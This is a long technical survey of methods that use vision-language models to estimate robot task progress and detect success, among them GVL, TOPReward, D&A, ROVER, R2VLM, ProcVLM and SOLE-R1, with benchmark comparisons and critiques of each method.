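Ma and colleagues found that many low-scoring videos in DROID, a large collection of household manipulation, had camera angles that missed the robot's motion or hid the arm or the objects. The overhead camera on their own two-armed robot also showed too little detail, so average VOC was only 0.09 for opening a drawer and 0.19 for removing gears, although every demonstration had succeeded. A low VOC alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause was a bad attempt, a poor camera view, an unclear instruction or a refusal.

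This matters less if a person checks the flagged episodes. Budzianowski and colleagues applied GVL to datasets shared online by hobbyists and laboratories. In one, the task was to dig grass with a toy excavator and dump it in a truck. The instruction didn't specify how much grass was enough, and the scores often fell where they should have risen. In a set of chess moves, glare often obscured the view from the arm's camera. In another dataset, one of 150 episodes had a score curve unlike the rest and turned out to be a faulty recording of the task. These selected cases do not show how many bad episodes the method misses.

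### Detecting success

Ma and colleagues also turned VOC into a success detector, which counts an attempt as successful if its VOC is at least 0.5. They tested it on six simulated two-armed tasks, with 1,000 attempts per task by a policy that succeeded about half the time. The detector was right 71% of the time, or 75% when the model was given one solved example. When they instead showed the same model the whole video and asked directly whether the task had succeeded, it was right 62% of the time, or 63% when it reasoned in writing first.

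The direct question did especially badly on precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, scoring 0.33 against 0.71 for GVL. Its recall, the share of successes it accepted, was 0.73. These figures cannot describe a single pool in which half the attempts succeeded, because they would imply about 110 acceptances per 100 attempts. They may be averages over tasks with different success rates, so the size of the gap in precision is uncertain.

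The detector also measures success indirectly, because VOC depends only on the order of the scores. A robot that carries the cup smoothly towards the shelf but stops just short produces a steadily rising curve and passes, while one that drops the cup several times before shelving it may be rejected. The rule works to the extent that failed attempts contain irregular or repeated movements, as they tended to here.

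*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 279 attempts by real robots, using Qwen3-VL-8B. VOC ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for sorting large amounts of data, but a robot that relied on VOC for rewards would often receive credit for failures.

### What shuffling leaves in place

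Shuffling keeps a frame's position in the prompt from showing when it occurred, but a model may still be able to recover the order from the images. Neighbouring frames in a video look alike, so a model could start from the anchor frame, repeatedly choose the most similar remaining frame, and restore much of the original sequence without knowing what the task is.

Schroeder and colleagues took expert demonstrations in simulated kitchens, inserted random movements, and calculated true progress from the positions of the gripper and objects. This gave 543 videos of 27 tasks, from almost perfect to completely aimless. On the near-perfect videos, GVL's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 or more with true progress for most types of task. The agreement got worse as the robot's behaviour did. True progress was less correlated with frame number when more of the video was off-task, but the correlation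 between GVL's scores and frame number stayed about the same.

The scores continued to follow time even though the prompt no longer revealed it. The model may be matching similar pictures, or it may describe the frames as if the instruction were being carried out. When Schroeder and colleagues checked GVL's frame descriptions for events such as picking up or dropping an object, the descriptions included nearly all the events that had happened, but only 20 to 50% of the events they reported were real. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. It also served to promote a rival method, although the comparison relied on true progress values from the simulator rather than on anyone's judgement.

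GVL also assumes that the frames have a correct order. Ma and colleagues argue that writing all the percentages in one answer keeps them consistent, because a model that has given one frame 50% is unlikely to give 50% to another. Avoiding repeated scores helps on a clean demonstration, but it is wrong for the cup, whose first and fourth frames should get nearly the same score. In stirring or wiping, dozens of frames may look the same, and any order among them is arbitrary.

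Shuffling is a bigger problem for tasks that require counting, such as shelving three cups. Liu and colleagues included such tasks in *RoboValue*, where robots return to similar-looking scenes after different histories. *ProgressCompass* (2026) gives an example for progress models in general, in which eight button presses all received the same value although the true score rose with each press. A model could in principle count the presses if the frames were in order, but after shuffling, the frames following the third and sixth presses may be indistinguishable. No model could then score them correctly except by luck.

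Ziakas and Russo make the broader objection that shuffling removes the order needed to distinguish folding a shirt from unfolding it. This is less of a problem for a progress score than the button example, because a half-folded shirt is half folded whichever way the robot is moving. The direction would matter for a value function.

### Open and newer models

GVL's first results came from two closed models, and the method has not worked well with open ones. Budzianowski and colleagues tested 13 models on four datasets from Open X-Embodiment, using 50 videos from each dataset and 15 shuffled frames per video. The table gives VOC for some of the models, with no examples and with two.

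| Model | NYU door opening | Berkeley MVP | CMU Stretch | NYU Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.92 → 0.97 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.72 → 0.87 | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.29 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.43 → 0.34 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.14 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.23 → 0.18 | −0.05 → 0.14 |
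| Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.02 → 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 → 0.05 | −0.02 → −0.04 | −0.05 → 0.03 | −0.04 → −0.02 |

Budzianowski and colleagues put the open models at roughly 60 to 70% of the closed models' performance. Without examples, the best open model reached 70 to 80% of the best closed model's performance on three datasets, but only about a fifth on the NYU Franka set. Larger models did better within each family, and the smallest were no better than chance. The benchmark also has two hidden datasets of electronics assembly, one with human hands and one with robot arms, where parts must fit to within less than a millimetre. The models did no better than chance on these without examples, and many scored only 0.1 to 0.3 with two examples.

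Newer open models still score well below Gemini. Across 33 datasets, Chen and colleagues found that GVL had an average VOC of 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 with Qwen3-VL-8B and −0.02 with Molmo2-8B.

GVL is also poor at ranking different attempts at a task, as one would expect because its scores are relative. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.31 on one simulated benchmark and 0.39 on another for GVL with GPT-5, and near zero on both for Qwen3-VL-8B. *RynnValue* (2026) reports an average of 0.20 for GVL on 976 real trajectories from six datasets. Models stronger than GPT-5 have since appeared and may do better.

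Chen and colleagues dispute that poor understanding of video explains the open models' poor results. GVL requires a model to keep to a fixed format through dozens of frames and to express its judgement as precise numbers, which language models are known to do unreliably. A model could recognise that the cup is on the shelf and still write a bad percentage. The gap between open and closed models fits this explanation, but it would look the same if the closed models were better at interpreting the pictures. A more direct test is to get the same open model's judgement without having it write a number.

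## Using the model's probability that the task is complete

Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. TOPReward, a training-free method from Chen and colleagues, gives a VLM the video up to some moment and a statement that the robot has completed the task. The score is the probability that the model's next word is "True", so the model never has to write a number.

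Chen and colleagues developed TOPReward for small open models. They attribute these models' poor results with GVL to having to write numbers. The clearest case is Molmo2-8B, whose VOC with GVL was exactly zero on most of the Open X-Embodiment datasets, which suggests that it rarely gave a usable set of numbers. With TOPReward, its VOC was 0.57 to 0.66 on four sets of robot videos where it had scored about zero with GVL.

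### From one probability to a curve

The prompt begins with the video. The text then states that the video shows a robot completing the task, gives the instruction, asks whether the statement is true, and ends with "The answer is:". For frames I₁ to I_t and an instruction x, the raw score is

r_t = log p("True" | I₁, …, I_t, x).

The natural logarithm of the probability is 0 when the model is certain the task is complete and becomes more negative as the probability falls. A score of −1 means a probability of 37%, −6 means 0.25% and −8 means 0.03%. The rise from 0.03% to 0.25% would be almost invisible on a plain probability scale, but it is a clear step of 2 on the logarithmic scale.

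Hu and colleagues measured how much this matters on their 500 simulated videos, in which the task advances at every step. With Qwen3-VL-8B and the correct instruction, the score rose during 66% of the average video. When they ignored rises of 0.0001 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, the share fell to 64% for the logarithm and 35% for the plain probability.

To produce a curve, TOPReward repeats the question for K prefixes of the video, which all start at the first frame and end at evenly spaced points. For the six frames of the cup, the model could see frame 1, then frames 1 and 2, and so on up to the whole video. This takes K runs of the model, whereas GVL takes one. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open library for robot learning, includes a version of Chen and colleagues' method and uses 15 prefixes per video when labelling a dataset. Hu and colleagues scored every frame of longer simulated videos,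 which took about 390 runs and 2.9 million input tokens per video.

The frames stay in chronological order, so the model can in principle count how many cups the robot has already shelved, which GVL's shuffling makes impossible. But each clip is longer than the last, so its length reveals how much time has passed.

The question is also about completion rather than progress. For the cup, the correct answer is "False" for the first five prefixes and "True" for the sixth. A model that was always right and fully confident would therefore produce a flat line and then a sudden jump, as a success detector does. The curve is gradual only because the model is uncertain, and usually becomes less uncertain as the video approaches a finished task, so a half-finished task need not score halfway.

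### Why the answer is a single word

Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the instruction itself, by measuring how likely the model was to write it after seeing the video. For an instruction with n tokens x₁ to x_n, that score is

log p(x | I₁, …, I_t) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | I₁, …, I_t, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

It worked less well because objects in view make their names more likely whether or not the task is done. In "put the cup on the shelf", a visible cup raises the probability of "cup" and a visible shelf raises that of "shelf", even if the cup is still on the table. Words such as "the" mostly follow from grammar. The sum therefore depends little on where the cup is, much the same problem as with CLIP. The probability of "True" depends on the whole statement, although it may still be based on the objects the model recognises.

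The choice of answer word also matters. Chen and colleagues compared several words and chose "True" because its average probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. The method needs no training, but choosing the word required some attempts with known outcomes.

### What rescaling removes

A progress score should run from 0 to 1, while the raw score has no lower limit. TOPReward therefore rescales the scores within each video:

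s_t = (r_t − r_min) / (r_max − r_min + ε),

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest raw scores in that video and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the raw score rises from −8 to −1 in a successful attempt, but only from −8 to −6 in a failed one. The last two columns use a fixed scale that Hu and colleagues tried, which maps a raw score of −30 to 0 and a raw score of 0 to 1 for every video.

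| Part of video seen | Success, raw | Failure, raw | Both, rescaled within the video | Success, fixed scale | Failure, fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| One quarter | −6.25 | −7.5 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Half | −4.5 | −7 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Three quarters | −2.75 | −6.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| End | −1 | −6 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Rescaling within each video makes the two curves identical, even though the model's probability of success was about 150 times as high in the first attempt as in the second (37% against 0.25%). The fixed scale preserves this difference, but it gives the untouched scene a score of 0.73 instead of 0.

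Rescaling within a video also requires the whole video, because nobody knows the highest score until the attempt is over. A robot that rescaled using only the scores so far would get 1 at every new high, so in this example both attempts would get a rescaled score of 1 from the second measurement on.

The rescaled curve works for plotting progress or comparing moments within one recorded demonstration. Ranking attempts, detecting success and rewarding a robot while it works all need the raw score or a fixed transformation of it. In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues left TOPReward's scores unscaled when comparing attempts, because rescaling would have made most attempts end near 1. LeRobot's version also returns the raw score and lets the user set a threshold for success. A threshold that works for one task may not work for another, because the wording of the instruction and the camera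 view can also affect the probability.

### Progress on expert videos

Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, with 20 videos from each, and on a new benchmark called ManiRewardBench. The benchmark has 653 videos of 130 tasks, recorded with Franka arms, low-cost SO-100 and SO-101 arms, and one- and two-armed YAM robots. The tasks include folding a towel, building a pyramid of blocks, turning a banana 90 degrees and pressing two keys in the right order. Annotators divided each task into steps and marked when each step began and ended. The progress test uses 497 successful videos of 113 tasks.

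| Method and model | VOC, Open X-Embodiment | VOC, ManiRewardBench | Success detection, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.316 | 0.73 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.874 | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.890 | 0.864 | 0.965 |

With the 8B model, TOPReward beat GVL on every one of the 33 datasets. On ManiRewardBench it also beat Robometer, which scored 0.858.

This is strong evidence that the model's probabilities contain more information about the order of events than the numbers it writes. It's weaker evidence that the probabilities measure progress, because VOC doesn't use ManiRewardBench's step annotations. TOPReward uses a probability instead of a written number, but unlike GVL it also keeps the frames in order, so some of the gain may come from the ordering alone.

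Results on failed attempts add to the doubt. In the first version of the paper, TOPReward's average VOC was 0.946 on failures and 0.943 on successes. Chen and colleagues explain that the failing robots often made some progress and then moved aimlessly. The correct curve would then rise and level off, which can still give a high VOC. But if the scores had levelled off for much of the video, small fluctuations should have lowered VOC at least slightly. A score that rose only with the length of the clip would also give equal values for successes and failures.

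Other groups' tests gave lower scores for TOPReward. On videos from outside the training data of the models it compared, the Robometer paper reports a VOC of 0.80 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer, with Kendall's tau values of 0.45 and 0.64. Each group's own method therefore scored highest in that group's test. The two groups also calculated VOC differently, since Chen and colleagues used Spearman's correlation and the Robometer paper used Pearson's. In their survey, Liang and colleagues report a VOC of only 0.379 and a tau of 0.081 for TOPReward on robots running learned policies.

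### Detecting success

The success test used 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. ROC-AUC, shown in the last column of the table, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TOPReward's 0.939 means that it correctly ordered about 18,170 of the 150 × 129 = 19,350 possible success-failure pairs. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted as the threshold changes.

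Robometer scored 0.930. With only 279 attempts, the difference is too small to show which model is better, even though Robometer was trained on more than a million trajectories and the other model had no reward training.

The score behind this result is not simply the raw r_t. Chen and colleagues combined two measures, a and b:

success score = z(a) + z(b).

The first, a, is how much the gap between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" grows from the early prefixes to the late ones. The second, b, comes from a separate yes-or-no question about the full video. The function z puts a and b on a common scale by subtracting the average over all the test attempts and dividing by the standard deviation. A robot judging a single attempt would need the averages and standard deviations from earlier attempts.

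The simpler score, the average raw score over the last three prefixes, did much worse. Chen and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.654 for it on their project page, compared with 0.519 for GVL. That earlier test used a different set of 156 attempts, so comparing 0.654 with 0.939 does not show how much of the improvement came from the new score. But the gap suggests that a simple threshold on log p("True") may be far less reliable than 0.939 implies.

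### Sensitivity to the prompt and the model

Chat models normally receive input in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. TOPReward works best without one. Adding a template reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's average VOC from 0.945 to 0.500 across three of ManiRewardBench's robot sets, and from 0.947 to 0.269 on the two-armed robot. Molmo2-8B's average fell from 0.652 to 0.523. Chen and colleagues suggest that plain text is closer to pretraining, in which the model learned to continue text rather than answer messages.

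They give the same explanation for the poor results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface always adds a template. On Open X-Embodiment, TOPReward's VOC with Gemini was 0.430, against GVL's 0.572, and GVL did better on 24 of the 33 datasets. The explanation is plausible, but they could not turn the template off to check it.

A larger or newer model does not always help. Qwen3-VL-32B had a lower VOC than the 8B model on ManiRewardBench, although it was better at detecting success. This may be because a more capable model assigns a lower probability of completion to an unfinished task, which would flatten the early part of the curve, but the experiments did not test this.

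Hu and colleagues found a larger drop with Qwen3.6-27B. On their simple simulated videos, its VOC was 0.452, compared with 0.930 for Qwen3-VL-8B, even after they tried other prompts and templates and switched the model's written reasoning on and off. The same model had reached 0.64 with GVL-style percentages. They suspect that Qwen3.6-27B's template is partly responsible, but they did not isolate the cause. Probabilities are not always better than written numbers, so anyone adopting a new model has to test both.

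Their paper also includes a simulated video in which a robot was told to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. The robot turned on the stove, accidentally switched it off again and then placed the pot, so the task was never complete. Yet Qwen3-VL-32B's raw score ranged from −12.9 to −0.0014, and the highest score corresponds to a 99.9% probability of "True". It's unclear from one video how common such errors are. It's also impossible to tell from the probability alone whether the model failed to detect the stove switching off or detected it and still rated the task complete.

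## Describing events or steps before giving a score

A VLM can also describe what happened in a video, or list the steps in a task, before it gives a score. The score should then depend on the written account instead of an assumption that the robot did as it was told. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem using a video of a robot folding a shirt. They told GPT-5.3 that the robot was "unfolding the shirt" and asked for a reward at each time step. The model wrote a short program that measured the average pixel change between consecutive frames and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

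This program gives the highest score to the frame with the most movement, so a robot resting beside a finished shirt gets a score near 0.

With an expert demonstration and the correct instruction, direct prompting usually gave sensible scores that ended at 1.0, but scores often rose during failed attempts too. Memmel and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Training on human feedback makes models less likely to contradict the user, so a model given the instruction "unfolding the shirt" assumes that the robot is doing so and takes a shortcut to produce numbers.

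The shirt example is weak evidence for this diagnosis because pixel changes don't depend on the instruction, so the program would have given the same scores for "fold the shirt". The model may just have skipped looking at the pictures. The invented events in GVL's frame descriptions fit the diagnosis better, because the model described steps that the instruction implied but the robot never performed.

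### How D&A works

Describe & Assess (D&A) is a training-free method that calls a VLM three times. The calls share no conversation history, so each has only the information that the method passes to it.

1. The first call receives the video and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, including those that don't matter for the task.
2. The second call receives the video and the list, but not the instruction. It describes each frame, and the prompt warns that the robot is imperfect and may do things that make no sense.
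3. The third call receives the instruction and the descriptions, but not the video. It writes a success criterion, which states what the scene would look like if the task were complete, and then gives each description a percentage.

With o for the frames, l for the instruction, and E, D and A for the three calls, the scores are

r = A(l, D(o, E(o, l))).

For the cup, the list might contain a cup, a shelf, a table and a plate. The description of frame 4 would place the cup on the table, and the criterion might be that the cup stands on the shelf and the gripper has let go. The third call can then give frame 4 a low score, because its prompt allows progress to fall. The prompt also forbids renaming objects to suit the task, so the model can't call a mug the missing cup.

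D&A typically reduces the video to eight frames and linearly interpolates the scores between them. If the robot drops the cup and picks it up again between two of those frames, the drop doesn't affect the scores. The second call also needs the whole video, so D&A can't produce scores until the attempt is over.

In one failed attempt, a robot had to measure exactly 16 g of coffee beans but stopped at 14.8 g, and its final score was 92%. In another, a robot had to turn on a lamp. Its score rose to 30% while the gripper touched the switch, then fell back to 0 by the end. The switch never moved, so the early credit was for reaching it.

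The third call can also explain a failure and suggest a correction. Memmel and colleagues tested this with a language model that wrote code to control a simulated robot and could try each task repeatedly. It solved 40.6% of the starting situations when given its earlier code and whether each attempt had succeeded, and 51.4% when also given D&A's comments.

### Which parts of D&A help

Memmel and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured Kendall's tau on a test set from the Robometer paper. All versions used Gemini 3.7 Flash.

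| Object list | Description without the instruction | Success criterion | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.486 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.561 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.343 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.546 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.457 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.626 |

A description written without the instruction made the ranking worse unless the model also had the object list. Without the list, the description often left out an important object or named it too vaguely, and the third call had no video to check. Asking only for a success criterion produced about half of the total gain and needs only one call.

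The paper's text reports gains of 0.18 from the success criterion and 0.26 from the full method, but the scores in its table give gains of 0.075 and 0.14. Both larger figures would fit a starting score of about 0.37, so they may come from a different run of the direct prompt. The smaller gains are safer to use because they follow from the listed scores.

The experiment also only partly tests the confirmation-bias explanation, because it has no version in which the model writes a separate description with the instruction visible. The results therefore don't show whether hiding the instruction helps or whether any careful description would work as well.

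### D&A-Bench

For a harder test, Memmel and colleagues recorded 27 successful and 27 failed attempts at 14 tasks with a two-armed YAM robot. The tasks include building a tower of five blocks, spelling a word and unplugging only the white cable. Each task's instruction has ten versions, nine of them paraphrased by a language model.

| Method | Model | Kendall's tau | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| D&A | GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 | – |
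| D&A | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Robometer | Trained from Qwen3-VL | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Direct prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| RoboReward | Trained from Qwen3-VL | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| GVL | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.24 | 0.49 |

If no scores tied, D&A's tau of 0.67 would mean it ordered about 84% of the success-failure pairs correctly, compared with 78% for Robometer and 72% for the direct prompt. The direct prompt ranked the pairs less accurately but had the highest VOC in the table, as one would expect from a model whose scores also rise during failures.

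The fairest comparison is between D&A and the direct prompt, because both used the same model. The gap between D&A and TOPReward is harder to interpret because TOPReward used a much smaller model. The sample was also small, at 54 recordings, and D&A's developers chose the tasks. Several of these tasks depend on counting or reading, which suits a method that puts everything into words.

### Stronger base models

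A prompt can be used with a new model without retraining. Memmel and colleagues tried D&A on 28 models from four families, and the ranking was generally better with more capable models. These are the results for four Gemini models on the Robometer test set.

| Model | Direct prompt | D&A, medium reasoning | D&A, low reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.280 | 0.379 | 0.418 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.278 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
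| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.517 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 0.620 | 0.591 |

D&A raised tau for all four models, but using a better model raised it more. With the direct prompt, going from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro added 0.235, more than D&A added for any model. Less reasoning gave a better result in three of four cases, so D&A's advantage doesn't come from longer thinking. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, changing only the reasoning setting changed tau by 0.09. The success criterion added less than that in the previous experiment, so small differences between versions of the method may not be reliable.

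On the same test set, D&A reached 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon, ahead of Robometer's 0.648. But with Argon, the direct prompt did just as well. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained Argon on these videos, since Google advertises the model for estimating progress. D&A did improve Argon's results on D&A-Bench, which Google could not have used for training.

On RoboReward's benchmark, where models grade the end of an attempt from 1 to 5, D&A with GPT-6 Astra had a mean error of 0.63. The older GPT-5.5 had the same mean error with a direct prompt and very high reasoning effort. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to prefer D&A when a strong model is available.

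### ROVER: dividing the task as the video plays

D&A describes the scene without listing the steps of the task. Other methods list the steps and score the robot by how many it has completed. ROVER, the training-free method that Schroeder and colleagues compared with GVL, does this recursively. The model goes through the frames in order and opens a subtask, which can open further subtasks, whenever the robot needs to do something new, such as grasping a door handle. Each subtask has its own line of reasoning, which starts from the latest frame and returns only its last frame and description to the main task.

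The model sees at most three frames at a time: the first frame of the current subtask, the previous frame and the new one. It estimates what percentage of the subtask is complete. ROVER divides this percentage by the number of subtasks and adds the result to the total score at the end of the previous subtask. If the cup task consists of picking up the cup and placing it, and the placing is 40% complete, the total is 50 + 40/2 = 70%.

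This sum handles setbacks badly. If the cup falls back onto the table during the second subtask, the score for that subtask can drop to 0, but the robot keeps the 50% for picking up the cup. The total can fall further only if the model gives a negative percentage.

On the 543 simulated kitchen videos, ROVER and GVL did about equally well when the robot behaved almost perfectly, but ROVER tracked true progress much better when the robot wandered or failed. Some of this gain comes from showing the model fewer frames. GVL made false statements more often once the prompt held more than ten frames, and a version of ROVER that kept the three-frame window but did not divide the task into subtasks matched or beat GVL on short tasks such as switching an appliance on. Dividing the task helped mainly when it had several parts, such as moving an object from one place to another.

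### R2VLM: a written record that moves along with the video

ROVER relies on a frozen model to choose sensible subtasks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, trained a model, R2VLM, to keep a list of steps up to date. Each time, it receives the instruction, four frames from the latest two to four seconds of video, and the list it wrote last time. It marks which steps are complete, changes the list if necessary and gives a percentage:

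(c_t, p_t) = f(l, v_t, c_{t−1}),

where c is the written record, p the progress score and v the new piece of video. The record is the model's only memory of earlier pictures.

The training labels count completed steps and use elapsed time within each step. If k of n steps are complete and the current step runs from time a to time b, the label at time t is

p_t = 100 · (k/n + (1/n) · (t − a)/(b − a)).

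The progress label is 62.5% halfway through the third of four steps. The researchers also added misleading instructions that match only the beginning of a video. If a video shows someone heating an egg and the instruction is to put the egg in a bowl, the label stops rising once the video departs from the instruction.

R2VLM starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learns from written examples, then by reinforcement learning. The second stage rewards a small error, a score within the correct step, a correct judgement of whether the task is complete, and an improvement on the previous answer. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, and Ego4D, first-person videos of people at work. Errors are in percentage points, and "correct step" is the share of scores that fell within the right step.

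| Method | ALFRED, mean error | ALFRED, correct step | Ego4D, mean error | Ego4D, correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.4 | 51% | 25.0 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.9 | 34% | 26.9 | 25% |
| ROVER with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.4 | 31% | 39.8 | 17% |
| GVL, trained on the same videos | 6.2 | 83% | 26.8 | 26% |
| R2VLM, written examples only | 2.8 | 88% | 23.0 | 27% |
| R2VLM | 2.2 | 92% | 19.3 | 32% |

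If progress were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, always answering 50% would give an average error of about 25 points. Several models did no better, and even R2VLM was only moderately better on Ego4D. People in Ego4D do the same task in different ways, so a learned list of steps is less useful there than in ALFRED, where the steps follow a fixed order. Training on ALFRED alone gave an error of 25.0 points on Ego4D.

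Training on the right videos accounts for most of the improvement on ALFRED, since GVL's error was also low after training. ROVER had a larger mean error than the same model without ROVER's prompts, but it estimated the change from one moment to the next more accurately on both datasets. R2VLM's training and test videos show tasks done competently, with finished steps staying finished, so these results don't show whether the model would untick "put the cup on the shelf" if the cup fell off.

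### ProcVLM: listing what remains to be done

*ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses no written memory. Its model takes a short window of recent frames and the instruction, lists the remaining actions and then estimates progress. If a frame shows the gripper holding the cup, the model might list "place the cup on the shelf" and estimate progress at about 50%. A small extra network computes this score from the VLM's internal activity. On unfamiliar tasks, this gave a VOC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 when the same model wrote the score as text.

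For training, larger VLMs divided about 400,000 recordings from 30 datasets into subtasks. Each subtask gets a share of the total progress according to

w = clip(K · d/T, 0.75, 1.25),

where K is the number of subtasks, d the length of the subtask and T the length of the video. The clip function raises any value below 0.75 to 0.75 and lowers any value above 1.25 to 1.25. If three subtasks take 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, their weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, so they contribute 27%, 27% and 45% of the progress. This stops one slow step from taking over the scale.

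Within a subtask, the progress label increases with the visual change between neighbouring frames. GPT-5.3's program measured something similar, but here the subtask limits how much motion can raise the label. A robot that waves its arm during a grasp still receives a higher label, and the label never falls because changes are added and never subtracted.

ProcVLM starts from the small model Qwen3-VL-2B. Feng and colleagues showed it one successful demonstration of each task, then tested it on real-robot attempts from RoboFAC, a benchmark of robot failures. They also tested versions without the training on the 400,000 recordings (called pretraining in the table) and without the written list of remaining actions. The failure error is the distance between the model's highest score and the point where the attempt went wrong, as a share of the video. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient,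 measures how well the model separates successes from failures, where 0 is chance and 1 is no mistakes.

| Pretraining | Remaining actions | VOC on successes | Failure error | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.792 |
| Yes | No | 0.904 | 0.128 | 0.760 |
| No | Yes | 0.828 | 0.234 | 0.595 |
| No | No | 0.880 | 0.199 | 0.685 |

Listing the remaining actions improved the pretrained model by only 1 to 4% and made the other model worse on every measure. Writing down the steps seems to help only when the model can already choose them, and even then most of the benefit comes from the training.

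### SOLE-R1: explaining each change

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name. At each query, the model receives the instruction, the first frame, several recent frames and its own previous score. It explains what has just changed, whether the change helps, and what the robot should do next, then gives a score from −100 to 100. During training, the researchers sometimes left out the previous score so that the model wouldn't depend on it too much.

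The training set has 1.2 million explanations for 41,000 robot videos. In simulation, the correct score comes from the distances between the gripper, the object and its destination. Simple templates turn changes in these distances into sentences, such as "the gripper has moved closer", and a VLM rewrites them to add variety. Real videos lack these measurements, so their labels come from the order of the frames. The researchers play some sections backwards to create setbacks, and a VLM writes an explanation to match each label. They also added general exercises in judging positions and spotting differences between pictures.

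The model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, first learns to reproduce the explanations and scores. In this stage a wrong score costs little, because it is only a few tokens at the end of a long answer. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model gives several answers to the same question and training favours the ones with the highest reward. Most of the reward depends on accuracy:

accuracy reward = 1.5 · exp(−|p̂ − p| / s),

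where p̂ is the model's score, p is the correct score and s sets how quickly the reward shrinks as the error grows. Up to 0.5 more is available for an answer in the right format.

Robots that began with random movements and had SOLE-R1 as their only reward reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks when GPT-5 provided the reward. A version of SOLE-R1 trained without explanations gave flatter and noisier scores, and robots learned less from it. This is better evidence that written reasoning helps than the ProcVLM result, because it comes from robots that had to learn from the scores.

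Explanations still can't make up for what the model failed to see. When Schroeder and colleagues reviewed SOLE-R1's failures, 34% came mainly from missing a brief contact or change of state, and 29% from an unclear view of an object. Only 9% came from reporting a success that had not happened, compared with 42% for GPT-5.

A plausible explanation may also not be the reason for the score. For both SOLE-R1's real videos and R2VLM's training data, a language model wrote reasoning to fit a label it had been given. In one R2VLM example, the reasoning arrives at "around 65%", but the final answer is 67, which was the given label.

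### Wrong steps and imprecise words

The main advantage of a written procedure is that it can specify what to check. For example, the condition "the cup stands on the shelf and the gripper has let go" rules out a cup held just above the shelf, which CLIP might score almost as highly as the finished task. Feng and colleagues scored one video under two instructions, first to put an apple in a basket, and then to put the apple in the basket and move the basket to a corner. The progress curve changed with the instruction, as it should when the longer instruction leaves a step to complete, although this was a selected example.

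If the procedure is wrong, the score can be wrong throughout the video and still look convincing. Suppose a room has two shelves and the model writes down the lower one when the user meant the upper. If a robot carries the cup to the lower shelf, the score rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with a VOC of 1.0. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary or invalid subtasks can disrupt ROVER's reasoning in a similar way.

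Such mistakes are common in automatic annotations. Feng and colleagues had people check 92,465 of ProcVLM's training recordings, and only 49% had every subtask described correctly and timed to within a second. The share was 33% for DROID, where many instructions were missing or vague. One small error made a whole recording fail the check, so most individual labels may still have been usable. For the last stage of training, the researchers used only about 15,000 recordings that people had selected.

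R2VLM can correct its list of steps as the video progresses. In one video, its list at first left out washing the spinach, and it added that step when the video showed someone doing it. This works well if the person knows what to do. But if a robot picks up the wrong object, R2VLM could add that mistake to the list as a step of the task, which would be another form of confirmation bias.

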